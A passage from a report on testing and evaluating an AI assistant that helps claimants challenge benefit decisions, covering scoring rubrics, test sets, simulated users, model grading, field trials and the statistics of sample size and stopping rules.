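Institutions backed down fastest when the harm was obvious, the responsible body was clear and a replacement was ready. In 2020 the British government withdrew an algorithm for grading school exams within days of the results and used teachers' assessments instead. Publicity alone achieved less, and even a large coalition could fail without a court or regulator able to enforce a decision. Claimants should therefore propose a practical replacement. For example, when travel records wrongly flag a claimant,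 the agency could check payroll records before stopping any payment, as HMRC did in its pilot.

An agency may also take years to carry out a promise to change the system. Idaho agreed in 2017 to replace its formula and still hadn't fully done so by 2026. The operator should keep counting after the agency announces a fix. If travel records still account for 30 of every 100 successful appeals, an adviser should check when the agency made those decisions, because appeals against decisions from before the fix will keep arriving for months. If many of the decisions came after the fix, the operator can take the new cases back to the ombudsman or the court.

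## Testing the assistant before release

If an assistant misreads one kind of letter, it will misread that letter for everyone who receives it. British benefit appeals take about nine months, so thousands of people could rely on the faulty advice before the first of them lost a hearing. The operator therefore has to look for such faults before release, using cases where a mistake harms nobody.

### Seven separate scores

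An assistant can write beautifully clear letters and miss deadlines. Testers should therefore score its advocacy in seven parts:

| Score | What testers check | Example of a severe error |
|---|---|---|
| Deadlines and safety | It finds the right date, files in time and passes urgent cases to a person | It takes a decision for a reminder, and the time limit runs out |
| Correct law | It applies the rules in force on the date of the decision | It fights a universal credit debt with a carer's allowance rule |
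| Correct facts | Every factual sentence has a source that supports it | It mentions a job the claimant never had |
| Best argument found | It finds the strongest argument, even if nobody asked about it | It negotiates instalments on a debt the agency can't prove |
| Honest merits estimate | Its stated chances match real results | It tells someone with a strong case to give up |
| Clear language | The claimant can explain the decision and her next step | She doesn't realise that an appeal could end her award |
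| Respect for her choice | It explains the risks, then does what she decides | It files an appeal she had decided against |

Published standards cover only parts of this list. *Existing Standards for AI-Powered Business-to-Consumer Lawtech* (2026), a review for the regulator that oversees legal services in England and Wales, examined 234 documents from 70 organisations. Very few were written for legal AI that consumers use directly, and most assumed a lawyer would mediate between the software and the client. The documents were weakest on how software should recognise vulnerable users.

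The most useful work on AI answers is *Measuring What Matters* by Margaret Hagan, who directs Stanford's Legal Design Lab. She had 46 members of the public try AI legal help and asked 21 legal professionals to rank the qualities of a good answer. Her four criteria are that an answer should be accurate, give concrete steps, help people feel able to act, and avoid frightening them out of acting. Both groups gave legal citations a low priority. The most harmful mistakes concerned procedure, such as a wrong filing deadline in an answer that otherwise sounded right.

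Hagan also argues that a slightly less precise answer can be more useful than an exact one if it tells people what to do. Deadlines are an exception, because a claimant needs the actual date, whereas one of Hagan's examples of a good answer tells a tenant to respond within a short time, "often 7 days". Hagan's point that using a right can be risky applies better to claimants. A tenant who is legally entitled to withhold rent may still face eviction for doing it, and a claimant who exercises her right to appeal may lose her existing award.

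The Stanford Legal Design Lab's *Quality Metrics for AI at Justice Tasks* sorts criteria for judging AI legal help into six groups, including accuracy, presentation, bias and the sources of the content. The criteria go back to Hagan's 2023 paper *Good AI Legal Help, Bad AI Legal Help*. Some work as pass-or-fail checks, such as whether an answer misstates a procedure, a law or a form the person needs.

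For whole cases, the best model is the peer review of legal aid lawyers in England and Wales. The Legal Aid Agency's *Independent Peer Review Process Document* (2026) explains that an experienced lawyer in the same field reads 12 of a firm's files. The reviewer looks at the information the firm gathered, the advice it gave and the steps it then took, and rates the work from 1 to 5:

| Rating | Name | Typical signs |
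|---|---|---|
| 1 | Excellence | Full, correct advice and excellent tactics |
| 2 | Competence plus | Full, correct advice and a proactive approach |
| 3 | Threshold competence | Adequate advice that may overlook linked issues |
| 4 | Below competence | Inadequate advice, and some cases handled without reasonable care |
| 5 | Failure in performance | Work that could harm a client's case, or no meaningful service |

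Firms need a review score of 3 to meet their contract. A benefits assistant should aim for a 2, the better score, because a firm can get a 3 while answering only the question the client brought. The agency has carried out more than 6,600 reviews since 2005, but currently covers only crime, family, housing, immigration and mental health, so an operator would have to write the criteria for benefits with welfare rights advisers. It could also adopt a mark used by the Scottish Legal Aid Board, whose reviewers can record that a file doesn't contain enough information to judge.

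### Why an average hides severe errors

Suppose testers run two assistants through the same cases and record the percentage that each one passes:

| Score | Assistant A | Assistant B |
|---|---|---|
| Deadlines and safety | 90 | 100 |
| Correct law | 96 | 92 |
| Correct facts | 97 | 93 |
| Best argument found | 94 | 86 |
| Honest merits estimate | 95 | 88 |
| Clear language | 99 | 90 |
| Respect for her choice | 98 | 90 |
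| Average | 95.6 | 91.3 |

Assistant A has the better average, but it fails one person in ten on deadlines and safety. Its excellent prose doesn't help someone whose appeal the tribunal refuses to hear. For the five employment contracts that Lauritsen and Westermann tested, the three checks average 73%. That looks tolerable, but four of the contracts broke the instructions.

The Legal Aid Agency tells legal aid reviewers to judge the pattern across the files, so they don't simply average their marks. It warns that good work in some files will not necessarily balance poor work in others.

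Testers also need to record how much harm each mistake could do. The Stanford Legal Design Lab has drafted a protocol, adapted from medicine, that lists mistakes and harms separately. In its example, a chatbot gives a tenant the wrong period for paying overdue rent. The tenant sends the answer to the landlord, who gives in, so the mistake does no harm. Nobody is harmed in a test, so testers have to judge what harm a mistake could have done if nobody had caught it. A misspelt street name in a letter may do no harm, but if it is in the claimant's own address, she might never receive notice of her hearing.

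### Building the test set

Closed cases are a good place to start because testers know how they ended. California publishes its benefit hearing decisions, and advice organisations hold old files that they could use with their clients' consent. But the result alone doesn't show what good advice would have been, since a well-advised claimant can lose. Two advisers should each read only the papers available at the time, write down the advice they would have given, and settle their differences before they learn the result. They should also apply the law in force at the time. According to the Legal Aid Agency's *Updated Peer Review Quality Guides and Criteria Sheets* (2026), legal aid reviewers similarly judge work by the standard in force when the lawyer did it, even if that means filling in two criteria sheets.

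Testers can also find realistic material in data on mistakes in real cases. *LLMs in social services* (Gosciak, Giannella and colleagues, 2026) describes 770 multiple-choice questions about California's food benefit, based on federal data of this kind. GPT-4 helped draft the questions, and two experts checked each answer. In 25 questions, the right answer depends on a combination of facts about the client. For example, an older person can deduct the cost of travelling to a medical appointment, but a younger adult without a disability can't. Testers can copy this by changing one fact that should alter the advice and another, such as the claimant's name, that shouldn't.

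Developers can test the assistant on cases from the historical scandals in which official sources were wrong. In a Robodebt case, the assistant receives the agency's first letter, which states a correct annual income. It passes only if it asks when the claimant earned the money before she confirms the total. The documents it can search should include the Ombudsman's misleading report. In a second version, the claimant earned a steady wage and owes the debt, and the assistant has to tell her so. In the Dutch case, set in 2018, the assistant should work out that a proportionate debt would be €400 rather than €10,000, and warn the parent that the highest court has repeatedly rejected the argument for proportionality.

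The outcomes of both scandals are in current models' training data, so a test that mentions Robodebt measures recall. Testers should move the facts to an invented country with its own benefits act and court rulings. They should also change the names, dates and amounts in published closed cases, because those decisions may be in the training data too.

The test set should include some appeals that the claimant can't win. For example, a claimant wants to appeal against a universal credit debt because the department caused the overpayment, but the amount is right. The assistant should explain that she will lose, offer to help with a repayment plan, and keep to that answer when she repeats herself angrily. Each of these cases should be paired with a similar one where the claimant has a good argument, such as the same debt with a wrong amount, so that an assistant that discourages everyone doesn't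 pass.

The last group consists of pairs of cases with the same facts, one told in fluent language and the other in broken language. Suppose testers run 200 pairs, and the assistant gets both versions right or both wrong in 176. It fails only the broken version in 18 pairs and only the fluent version in 6. Its failure rate is therefore six percentage points higher on the broken versions, a gap that an overall pass rate would not show. If language made no difference, the 24 pairs with different results should split about equally, and a split at least as uneven as 18 to 6 would occur by chance only about 2% of the time.

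Translations need their own tests. The New Jersey State Policy Lab (2026) reports that food benefit chatbots in some American states struggle with complicated eligibility questions and perform inconsistently in Spanish.

Part of the test set should stay hidden from the developers. Otherwise they may fix only the test cases the assistant fails and leave the underlying fault in place.

### Scoring the merits estimate

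A single case can't show whether an estimate of "a 70% chance of winning" was accurate, so testers have to group cases that received the same estimate. If the assistant gives 50 claimants a 70% chance, about 35 of them should win. If only 25 do, its estimates are too optimistic.

An assistant could pass this check without being useful. Suppose 60 of 100 closed cases succeeded. An assistant that estimates a 60% chance of success for everyone is right on average but doesn't help anyone decide whether to contest. A more useful one would estimate 80% for 50 cases, of which 40 succeeded, and 40% for the other 50, of which 20 succeeded.

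The Brier score separates the two. For each case, it squares the difference between the stated chance of winning and the result (1 for a win, 0 for a loss). The score is the average of these squares across all cases, and lower is better.

| Assistant | Calculation | Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| Always says 60% | 0.6 × 0.4² + 0.4 × 0.6² | 0.24 |
| Says 80% (half the cases) | 0.8 × 0.2² + 0.2 × 0.8² | 0.16 |
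| Says 40% (the other half) | 0.4 × 0.6² + 0.6 × 0.4² | 0.24 |
| Second assistant overall | (0.16 + 0.24) ÷ 2 | 0.20 |

The closed cases have to resemble future users' cases. If all the closed cases reached a hearing, the weakest claims had probably dropped out already, and an assistant tuned on those cases would give new users too much hope.

### Simulated claimants

The assistant has to get facts from the claimant as well as read her file. Testers can have a second language model play the claimant. They give it her letter and a description of her circumstances and manner, and it answers the assistant's questions. One computer can run thousands of these conversations overnight.

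The transcript often shows mistakes that aren't visible in the final answer. In *HoosierHelp* (2026), a test of social service referrals with 240 simulated conversations, AI agents often recommended a plausible service after dropping some of the user's requirements. A benefits assistant could likewise recommend a relevant advice centre without accounting for the claimant being unable to travel there.

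Simulated people are easier to help than real ones. In *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026) gave 165 customer service tasks to 451 people and 31 simulators. The simulators cooperated too readily, supplied all their information at once, showed little real confusion and rated the service too generously. The best simulator scored 76 out of 100 for resemblance to people, while groups of people compared with one another scored 92.7. More capable models weren't reliably better at simulating people.

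In *Lost in Simulation*, Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026) found that the choice of user simulator alone could change an agent's success rate by up to nine percentage points. With real users in the United States, the agent succeeded in 50.6% of tasks for speakers of Standard American English and 39.4% for speakers of African American Vernacular English. Among people aged 55 and over, the rates were 52.1% and 33.4%. The simulators also predicted the agent's success less accurately for speakers of African American Vernacular English. The agent was a 2024 model handling shop orders, so the exact gaps may not apply to a new benefits assistant. But testing only with simulated users could miss a similar gap.

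Testers can make the simulation harder by having the simulated claimant hold back a fact until the assistant asks for it, send the wrong page, confuse two letters or stop replying. Before release, people who have claimed benefits, including older people and speakers of different dialects, should play the same parts.

### Grading by another model

A thousand conversations produce more text than advisers can read, so testers often have another model grade the conversations. This works best when the grading model is given the correct answer. In *Beyond Case Law* (2026), a model that received the official answers agreed with human graders in 88.3% of cases. It rejected 15% of the answers that the human graders accepted, mostly because it was too strict about incomplete ones, and accepted about 3% of those they rejected.

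Whole legal arguments are harder to grade. *LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad, Based on AI Attempting the Exam* (2025) tested models on a Polish qualifying exam for members of an appeal body. The best answers could look professionally drafted to non-experts, but across all the models, legal reasoning was accurate less than 40% of the time. A grader swayed by style could pass work like this, though those models are now old. *GPBam* (2026), a test built on German public law exams, notes that model graders differ in severity, are affected by the wording of their instructions and favour models from their own family. It cites research in which pooling three graders raised agreement with expert marks by up to 0.15 over the best single grader, on a scale where 1 means perfect agreement.

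Ordinary code should check dates and amounts, which have exact answers. A panel of models from different companies can grade the rest, as long as advisers read every case the panel marks as failing and a random sample of those it passes.

### Blind comparison by experts

Advisers remain the best judges of an argument's quality. In a blind comparison, a reviewer sees two letters about the same case without knowing who or what wrote them, and chooses which one to send. Magesh, Martin and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Generative AI in Benefits Administration*, preferred this method to numerical marks because one draft can be better than another in some respects and worse in others, and a direct choice makes reviewers weigh those differences.

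Comparing two letters can't show whether either is good enough, because one wins even if both miss the deadline. Reviewers therefore also need to check each letter separately for severe errors. Experts also disagree with each other, so two of them should mark some files independently. *Professional Competence, Peer Review and Quality Assurance*, by Sherr and Paterson, describes this check in the British legal aid reviews.

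### The Colorado unemployment trial

Magesh and colleagues used blind comparison to test a tool for the officials who decide unemployment claims in Colorado. When a worker and an employer disagree about why a job ended, the official sends them questions. The tool suggested topics and drafted the questions. It ran on a small open model inside the agency's systems, so claimants' records stayed there.

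Eight officials worked through 200 past claims from people who had quit their jobs. They used the tool in alternate weeks, and a random draw decided who started with it. The researchers assigned each claim to four officials, two with the tool and two without, and collected 788 drafts. Six reviewers from the agency then made 1,598 blind comparisons among drafts written with the tool, drafts written without it, the tool's unedited output, and the questions the agency had sent at the time.

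All eight officials called the tool useful, and six said they would use it regularly. Its unedited output also seemed better than the old questions. In 90 comparisons, reviewers preferred the tool's output 54% of the time and the old questions 31% of the time. If there were no real difference, a gap this large would appear about one time in ten (p = 0.1), so the evidence is suggestive but weak.

In the most important comparison, between officials with the tool and the same officials without it, the tool brought no measurable gain. Reviewers liked the two sets of drafts about equally (p = 0.37). The tool saved an average of four seconds per claim, which could easily be chance. Officials asked slightly more questions with the tool, an average of 4.3 instead of 3.8.

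These results are consistent because the officials also improved on past practice without the tool. Reviewers preferred the officials' unaided drafts to the old questions by 56% to 26%. The officials who volunteered may have been unusually skilled, they had no backlog, and the test screen set out each claim clearly. They may also have taken more care because researchers were watching (the Hawthorne effect). Without a control group, the agency could have credited the software with an improvement that came from the working conditions.

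The tool may have helped some officials more than others. Two of them said it often suggested topics they would have missed, and reviewers strongly preferred the drafts those two wrote with it. Two people are too few for a reliable finding, but the result justifies another trial. The trial measured the quality of the questions, and nobody knows whether better questions would have led to more correct decisions.

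An operator can copy the design with advisers. Each adviser would prepare some closed cases with the assistant and others without it, under the time pressure of an ordinary working day.

### The Los Angeles trial and pilot

The trial by Gosciak and colleagues tested what happens when the software is wrong. They recruited 125 caseworkers from nonprofit organisations in Los Angeles and gave each 45 of the food benefit questions. A control group of 31 answered without suggestions, while the other 94 saw a chatbot's suggestion beside each question. The researchers prepared correct and incorrect suggestions in advance, so they could set the chatbot's accuracy anywhere from 53% to 100%.

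| Chatbot's accuracy | Caseworkers' accuracy |
|---|---|
| No chatbot | 49% |
| 53–73% | 57% |
| 80–93% | 73% |
| 96–100% | 76% |

The best chatbots raised caseworkers' accuracy by 27 percentage points, and even the worst helped on average. But on questions where some caseworkers saw a wrong suggestion, seeing it lowered accuracy by 18 points compared with having no chatbot. On easy questions, which most caseworkers could answer alone, a wrong suggestion cut accuracy by about two-thirds, though the size of that drop is uncertain because the comparison included only four easy questions.

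The caseworkers couldn't tell an accurate chatbot from an inaccurate one. The correlation between perceived and actual accuracy was 0.04, where 0 means no relationship. They also ignored good advice, answering only 65% of the hard questions correctly even with a chatbot that was always right. An adviser who checks drafts may therefore approve bad ones or introduce errors into good ones, so the operator has to test the adviser and the software together.

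Multiple-choice questions probably overstate a chatbot's accuracy too, since claimants don't supply a list of possible answers. The company Nava had built a real chatbot for these caseworkers, and on 89 of the questions it scored 85% when it could choose from a list and 76% when it had to write its own answer.

Nava also ran a 14-week pilot with 61 caseworkers at six organisations. Chen, Esposito and colleagues report in *Evaluating a GenAI-powered assistive chatbot for caseworkers* that about 65% of those with access used the chatbot, sending an average of 14 questions each, and that use declined over time. The results on caseworkers' own burden were inconclusive. The chatbot's answers were at a 10th to 12th grade reading level, above the recommended 8th. Nava found that some caseworkers forgot the tool existed, while others worried that its rules were out of date and wanted to see when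 each answer was last updated.

Chen and colleagues, some of whom work for Nava, say the chatbot improves accuracy by an estimated 40%. This looks like the relative increase in the trial, where accuracy rose from 49% to an average of 70% with a chatbot. It doesn't mean that 40% more clients in the pilot received correct advice.

### GOV.UK Chat's accuracy

GOV.UK Chat shows how much repeated testing can improve a service. The Government Digital Service's *5 things we learned testing GOV.UK Chat* (2026) reports that accuracy rose from 76% when first measured to 90%, through the team's own work and better models. Two public pilots over 18 months drew more than 10,000 users and about 26,000 questions. Subject experts and automated tools graded the answers, and counted an answer as accurate only if it met every standard for published government content. Many of the inaccurate answers addressed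 only part of the question.

The chatbot also failed to answer some questions it should have been able to handle. The team taught it to ask for clarification, and it now answers 88% of questions within its scope. If the 90% accuracy rate applies to those answers, about 79% of in-scope questions get an accurate answer (0.88 × 0.90). An operator should publish both the answer rate and the accuracy rate, because an assistant can raise its accuracy by refusing hard questions.

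The 90% figure is an average across subjects from tax to visas, and a wrong office address counts as much as a wrong deadline. The graders also checked answers against government guidance, so a chatbot that repeated a mistake in the guidance would pass. That is tolerable in an information service but not in an assistant that has to challenge the government's reading of the law.

### How many tests are enough

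Suppose the assistant handles 300 test cases and misses no deadline. Its true failure rate could still be about 1%. If it were exactly 1%, the chance of getting through 300 independent tests without a failure would be

0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05.

A clean result would then happen about one time in 20, which is too often to rule out. Among 20,000 users who each have a deadline, a 1% failure rate would mean 200 missed ones. The same reasoning, at 95% confidence, gives these limits:

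| Tests | Missed deadlines | Highest rate still plausible | People among 20,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 0 | 9.5% | 1,900 |
| 300 | 0 | 1.0% | 200 |
| 300 | 1 | 1.6% | about 310 |
| 3,000 | 0 | 0.1% | 20 |

The first row matters for small groups. If only 30 of the 300 cases use broken English, a clean result is weak evidence of how the assistant handles people who write that way. The tests must also differ from one another. Running one letter 300 times, or 300 letters from a single template, mostly repeats the same test. If the developers correct a fault after the assistant fails a case, a second run on the same cases doesn't count, so they need new ones.

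Running 3,000 tests is affordable for deadlines because a program can produce letters with known dates, and testers can photograph them crumpled, cropped or in poor light. Conversations with real people cost far more, so testing alone can't bring every severe error down to a rate that low.

Having an adviser check the assistant's drafts can reduce the risk further. If the adviser catches nine out of ten missed deadlines, a 1% failure rate falls to 0.1%, or 20 people. The Los Angeles caseworkers followed wrong suggestions, so the operator shouldn't assume that an adviser will catch that many. The operator can test this by planting 50 wrong dates among ordinary drafts and counting how many the adviser finds.

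The operator should publish its release rule before testing starts, because a team that has spent a year on an assistant will be tempted to explain away a bad result. A reasonable rule would set a minimum for each of the seven scores and apply it separately to each benefit and language, and a high score on one measure would not make up for a low score on another. A missed deadline or an invented fact would stop the release until the developers found the cause and the assistant passed on new cases. An assistant that passes for housing costs in English but fails for disability benefits in Polish can open to the first group, as long as it tells the second group where to find an adviser.

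## Measuring whether the assistant helps in real cases

An assistant can pass every test before release and still make no difference to claimants, because some may never open it and others would have won without it. The operator can find out whether it helps only by following real cases, and has to choose carefully what to count.

### Why the success rate misleads

Suppose an agency decides 100 claims wrongly. Without help, 40 of the claimants appeal and 32 win. With the assistant, all 100 appeal and 70 win.

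| | Without the assistant | With the assistant |
|---|---|---|
| People with a wrong decision | 100 | 100 |
| Appeals | 40 | 100 |
| Wins | 32 | 70 |
| Wins as a share of appeals | 80% | 70% |
| Wins as a share of all wrong decisions | 32% | 70% |

The success rate falls by ten percentage points, but more than twice as many people get their money. If the original 32 still win, so do 38 (63%) of the 60 people who appealed only because of the assistant. Those 60 may have had less evidence or found the hearing harder, which could also be why they wouldn't have appealed alone.

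A funder that rewarded a high success rate would encourage the operator to turn people away. Suppose 32 people would have appealed and won their money without the assistant. If the assistant talked all but the 20 strongest claimants out of appealing and 18 of those 20 won, the success rate would be 90%, but 14 fewer people would get their money.

In real cases, nobody knows in advance which decisions are wrong, so the operator should calculate wins as a share of everyone it offered the assistant to, including people who gave up or never used it.

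### What to record

| Outcome | What to measure |
|---|---|
| Challenges | Whether each person challenged the decision, and whether they did so in time |
| Money | Arrears, changes in weekly benefit and cancelled debt, with losses subtracted |
| Time | Days from the notice to the final decision, and to the first correct payment |
| Worse decisions | Awards that fell or ended after a challenge |
| Dropouts | The stage at which people stopped, and why |
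| Distress | The same short questionnaire at the start and near the end |
| Advice not to challenge | What these people did next, and whether an adviser agrees with the advice |
| Language and disability | All of the above, separately for each group |

Time matters even when help doesn't change who wins. In *Legal Representation in Disability Claims*, Hoynes, Maestas and Strand (2022) found that having a representative at the first stage of an American disability claim raised the chance of an award at that stage by 23 percentage points and cut the chance of an appeal by 60 points. The share of people who eventually got an award didn't detectably change, but cases finished nearly a year sooner. Measuring only the final success rate would have missed this benefit. The study relied on differences in law firms' market shares between places and periods, so its conclusions depend on more assumptions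 than a randomised trial's would.

Users' impressions are a poor substitute for these records. *Before we bet big on AI, we need evidence it drives impact* (Arundel, 2025) cites a trial in which software developers thought AI tools had made them 20% more productive, although they took 19% longer to finish their tasks.

People the assistant advised not to challenge a decision are the hardest to follow, because most of them do nothing more and so never get a result. An adviser can review a random sample of their files. Suppose the assistant gave this advice to 1,000 people, and the adviser finds a good argument for a challenge in six of 100 files. That suggests about 60 of the 1,000 people had a good argument, though the true number could plausibly be anywhere from 22 to 126. The operator should contact the six at once and search the other 900 files for the same mistakes.

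### The Harvard study of unemployment appeals

Randomised studies of human help show how hard it is to tell whether an advocate changes the result. *Randomized Evaluation in Legal Assistance* (Greiner and Pattanayak, 2012) studied the Harvard Legal Aid Bureau, where law students supervised by experienced staff represent people in unemployment benefit appeals. In Massachusetts, these appeals are fresh hearings before an administrative judge, who questions each witness first.

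The bureau had more callers than it could represent. From summer 2008 to spring 2010, it checked callers' eligibility and asked for their consent, and a random draw then determined who would be offered representation. The students offered to represent 78 people and gave the other 129 the names and telephone numbers of other services.

| | Offered representation | Not offered |
|---|---|---|
| Won | 76% | 72% |
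| Typical time from interview to decision | 53.1 days | 37.3 days |

The difference in wins could easily be chance (p = 0.51). After adjusting for claimants' backgrounds, Greiner and Pattanayak estimated that an offer changed the probability of winning by somewhere between a drop of six percentage points and a rise of nine. The delay was very unlikely to be chance (p = 0.008), and probably arose because the students needed time to investigate and prepare. Claimants whose benefits the agency had wrongly refused had to wait longer without that income.

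Greiner and Pattanayak think the most likely explanation is that many of the callers didn't need the help. Of the callers who were appealing a refusal and weren't offered help, 65% won, compared with 47% of claimants appealing refusals across the state. Someone who finds a clinic and gets through on the phone may also be good at finding documents and answering questions. The judges may also have taken extra care with people who came alone, and the disputes were fairly simple. An assistant that claimants have to find for themselves could likewise attract those who need it least.

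The win rate also did not reflect a benefit to people outside the study. After one client's appeal went to court, the agency agreed to change a rule that had reduced some people's benefits indefinitely after they lost a seasonal part-time job.

### Being offered help and using it

The draw decided only who received an offer of representation. Just under 10% of the people with an offer ended up without a representative, usually because the students couldn't reach them before the hearing. Probably about 39% of the people without an offer found a representative elsewhere.

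Comparing the groups as the draw created them is more reliable than comparing everyone who had a representative with everyone who didn't. People who kept looking for a representative after Harvard turned them away were probably more persistent, and persistence also helps at a hearing. If they won more often, nobody could tell whether representation or persistence had made the difference.

But that comparison understates the effect of the help itself. Suppose having a representative raises anyone's chance of winning by ten percentage points. If 90% of one group and 39% of the other have a representative, the groups' win rates will differ by only about five points (10 × (0.90 − 0.39) = 5.1). The Harvard results are compatible with a difference of that size. Greiner and Pattanayak's estimate of the effect of actually having a representative ranged from a loss of 14 points to a gain of 23, which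 is too wide to be useful.

An operator needs to know the effect of offering the assistant and the effect of using it. The effect of offering it shows what the service achieves for everyone it tries to reach. If only 3% of people accept, excellent results for them don't make the service a success. The effect of using it shows whether the assistant works for people who open it. If it works well for them but the offer changes little overall, the operator should focus on reaching more people.

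### Objections to the study

Many legal aid lawyers reacted badly to the findings. *Service Delivery, Resource Allocation, and Access to Justice* (Selbin, Charn and colleagues, 2012) describes their main complaints. Critics said that the study should have measured representation rather than offers of it, and tested experienced lawyers rather than students. They also feared that research would divert money from clients and help politicians who wanted to abolish legal aid.

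Greiner and Pattanayak reply that a provider can control who gets an offer, but not who accepts it. They also defend the quality of the students' work, quoting a hearing officer who told them, "The Harvard kids know their cases." They concede that a lawyer with years of experience in these appeals might have done better, but say very few such lawyers existed.

Some legal services providers told Greiner and Pattanayak that choosing clients by a random draw was heartless. Greiner and Pattanayak answer that these providers were already turning people away for lack of staff, and the draw only made them notice it. Others objected that part of a lawyer's skill is knowing which cases need a lawyer. Researchers can test this with two draws. The first decides whether lawyers or chance will select clients from each group, and the second selects the clients in the groups left to chance. If lawyers choose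 well, the groups they selected from should do better overall. An operator could use the same design to test whether the assistant's merits estimates help direct scarce adviser time to the right people.

Selbin and colleagues accept the result but interpret it more hopefully. People may have been able to manage alone because experienced employment lawyers in Boston had brought many cases and pressed the agency to improve. If so, cutting legal aid because of the study might eventually make the hearings harder again. A trial that compares individual cases within one system can't test this.

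### Lawyers in eviction cases

Trials of legal help in housing courts have produced mixed results. In New York, *The Impact of Legal Counsel on Outcomes for Poor Tenants* (Seron et al., 2001) found that courts gave final judgment against 22% of tenants with a lawyer and 51% of those without. According to Greiner and Pattanayak, an offer of a lawyer also made cases last about a month longer. A tenant may welcome that delay because it means another month at home, but someone waiting for a benefit needs a quick decision.

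Greiner and Pattanayak later worked with Jonathan Hennessy on two trials in Massachusetts. Selbin and colleagues report that an offer of representation by experienced lawyers greatly improved tenants' results in a district court. *How Effective Are Limited Legal Assistance Programs?* (Greiner, Pattanayak and Hennessy, 2012) found no statistically significant benefit in a specialised housing court, though the comparison group there could get help from a lawyer for the day. J-PAL's *Legal Representation and Housing Court Cases in the United States* suggests that this limited help may have been unusually good, or that the court's forceful mediation left lawyers little room to change the outcome.

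The same could happen in a trial of an AI assistant. The assistant might look valuable compared with a leaflet but add nothing to a good adviser's help, so researchers need to state exactly what help the comparison group received.

### The trial of a housing advice chatbot

Housing Helper, the housing chatbot mentioned earlier, is being tested in a randomised trial in Southwark, London. The council identifies residents who might benefit from advice before they reach a crisis. Half of them, chosen at random, get access to the chatbot, which works in more than 100 languages, while the others receive the usual services. The trial covers about 9,000 households, according to Arundel and Whelan's *Building Capacity for AI and Evaluation in Homelessness Prevention*. There are no results yet. The final results are expected in spring 2027, according to the Centre for Homelessness Impact's *AI chatbot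 to offer housing advice*.

The trial measures how often the council owes people a homelessness duty, a legal obligation to help them. A fall could mean the chatbot helped people keep their homes, or that some homeless people never approached the council. A chatbot that explained people's rights well could also raise the figure by encouraging more of them to apply. The result will be easier to interpret if researchers can also find out where people are living.

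The trials closest to benefit appeals, in Colorado and Los Angeles, tested AI with officials and caseworkers, not claimants. Guarino's *Using AI to help SNAP recipients diagnose and restore lost benefits* describes a field test with about 1,300 Californians, in which an online tool helped people who had missed a payment because of a late form. The number of participants alone doesn't show how many would have got their benefits back without the tool.

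### A feasible trial

The British government's *Guidance on the Impact Evaluation of AI Interventions* (2025) advises evaluators to consider a randomised trial first, since it is often easy to control who can use software. Evaluators can randomise who gets access, when people get it, or who receives encouragement and training to use it.

An operator could run a trial with advice centres that already have more clients than they can help. Staff would first refer anyone facing prosecution, eviction or immediate danger to an adviser, outside the trial. They would ask everyone else for consent to take part and to let researchers see the agency's and tribunal's records. Everyone would learn their deadline and get help with a short protective filing. Half of the participants, chosen at random, would then get the full assistant, with an adviser checking its work, and the other half would get the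 centres' usual help.

The researchers need the official records because people who give up often stop answering questionnaires too. Before the trial starts, they should publish the main outcome they will measure, such as whether each person has a better decision 15 months later. A much shorter trial would miss many results because British appeals take so long. A survey given after the hearing but before the decision could ask how fair the process felt, so that winning or losing doesn't affect the answers. Greiner and Pattanayak planned to do this in a later study. Both groups have to go through the system at the same time because last year's cases are a poor baseline, as the Colorado trial showed.

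To detect a rise in success from 60% to 70%, the trial needs about 356 people in each group. This gives it an 80% chance of detecting a real effect of that size (its power) and a 5% risk of a false alarm if the assistant has no effect (its significance level). If *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the two success rates and *p* is their average, the number needed in each group is

*n* = [1.96 × √(2*p*(1 − *p*)) + 0.84 × √(*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂))]² ÷ (*p*₂ − *p*₁)².

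For 60% and 70%, this is (1.96 × √0.455 + 0.84 × √0.45)² ÷ 0.01 ≈ 356. Smaller effects need many more people:

| Situation | Success without the offer | Success with the offer | People in each group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone offered the assistant uses it | 60% | 70% | 356 |
| Only half of them use it | 60% | 65% | about 1,470 |
| The operator contacts everyone with an adverse decision, and few challenge it | 5% | 8% | about 1,060 |

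By this standard, the Harvard study's 207 cases were too few to detect a ten-point gain reliably.

Small groups need extra participants in the trial, just as they need extra test cases before release. If one participant in ten needs an interpreter, each half of the trial includes only about 36 such people. The operator should recruit more of them or report that it doesn't know whether the average result applies to them.

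### Whether it is fair to withhold help

A lottery is easiest to justify when there isn't enough help for everyone. *How Lawyers and Rental Assistance Impact Eviction Cases* (Proof Over Precedent, 2026) describes a programme in Memphis that couldn't provide lawyers for the thousands of tenants who faced eviction each month. A lottery was a fair way to choose among them and allowed a reliable evaluation. This argument is weaker for software, which can serve another person at little cost, but advisers still have limited time to check its work. It is also uncertain whether the assistant does more good than harm, so people in the group without it aren't necessarily worse off.

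Another option is to give the comparison group the same help later. *Using quantitative and qualitative data in health services research* describes a Newcastle trial of benefits advice for older people. The researchers thought it would be wrong to deny anyone the advice, so they gave it to the comparison group six months later. That delay is too long for a claimant who has one month to challenge a decision, so everyone in the proposed trial gets help with the first filing.

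The operator can also introduce the assistant in a few areas at a time, in random order. In Tulsa, Oklahoma, a coin flip decided which two of four postcode areas would get free eviction lawyers from September 2022, and the rest of the city followed in April 2024. Billy and Sukhatme (2025), in *Legal Aid in the Eviction Context*, planned to compare the areas and estimated that there would be 7,000 to 9,000 cases. Even with that many cases, the comparison has only four areas, so if a big landlord in one of them changed its eviction policy, the effect could be wrongly credited to the lawyers.

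People in the same area tend to have similar results because they deal with the same offices, so researchers need more participants if they randomise whole advice centres instead of individuals. With 50 participants per centre and a correlation of 0.02 between results within a centre, they need 1 + (50 − 1) × 0.02 = 1.98 times as many. That raises the number in each group from 356 to about 705, or 15 centres per group.

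### Stopping rules and incident reports

Before the trial starts, an independent committee should decide what would end it early. As before release, one missed deadline should be enough to pause enrollment until the operator finds the cause. If clearly more people lose existing awards with the assistant than without it, the committee should close it to anyone who already has an award, even if users gain money on average.

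Researchers need stronger evidence to stop a trial early because the assistant seems to work. If they check the results five times during the trial, using a 5% significance threshold each time, the risk of finding an effect that doesn't exist rises from 5% to about 14%. They should plan the number of checks in advance and set a stricter threshold for each.

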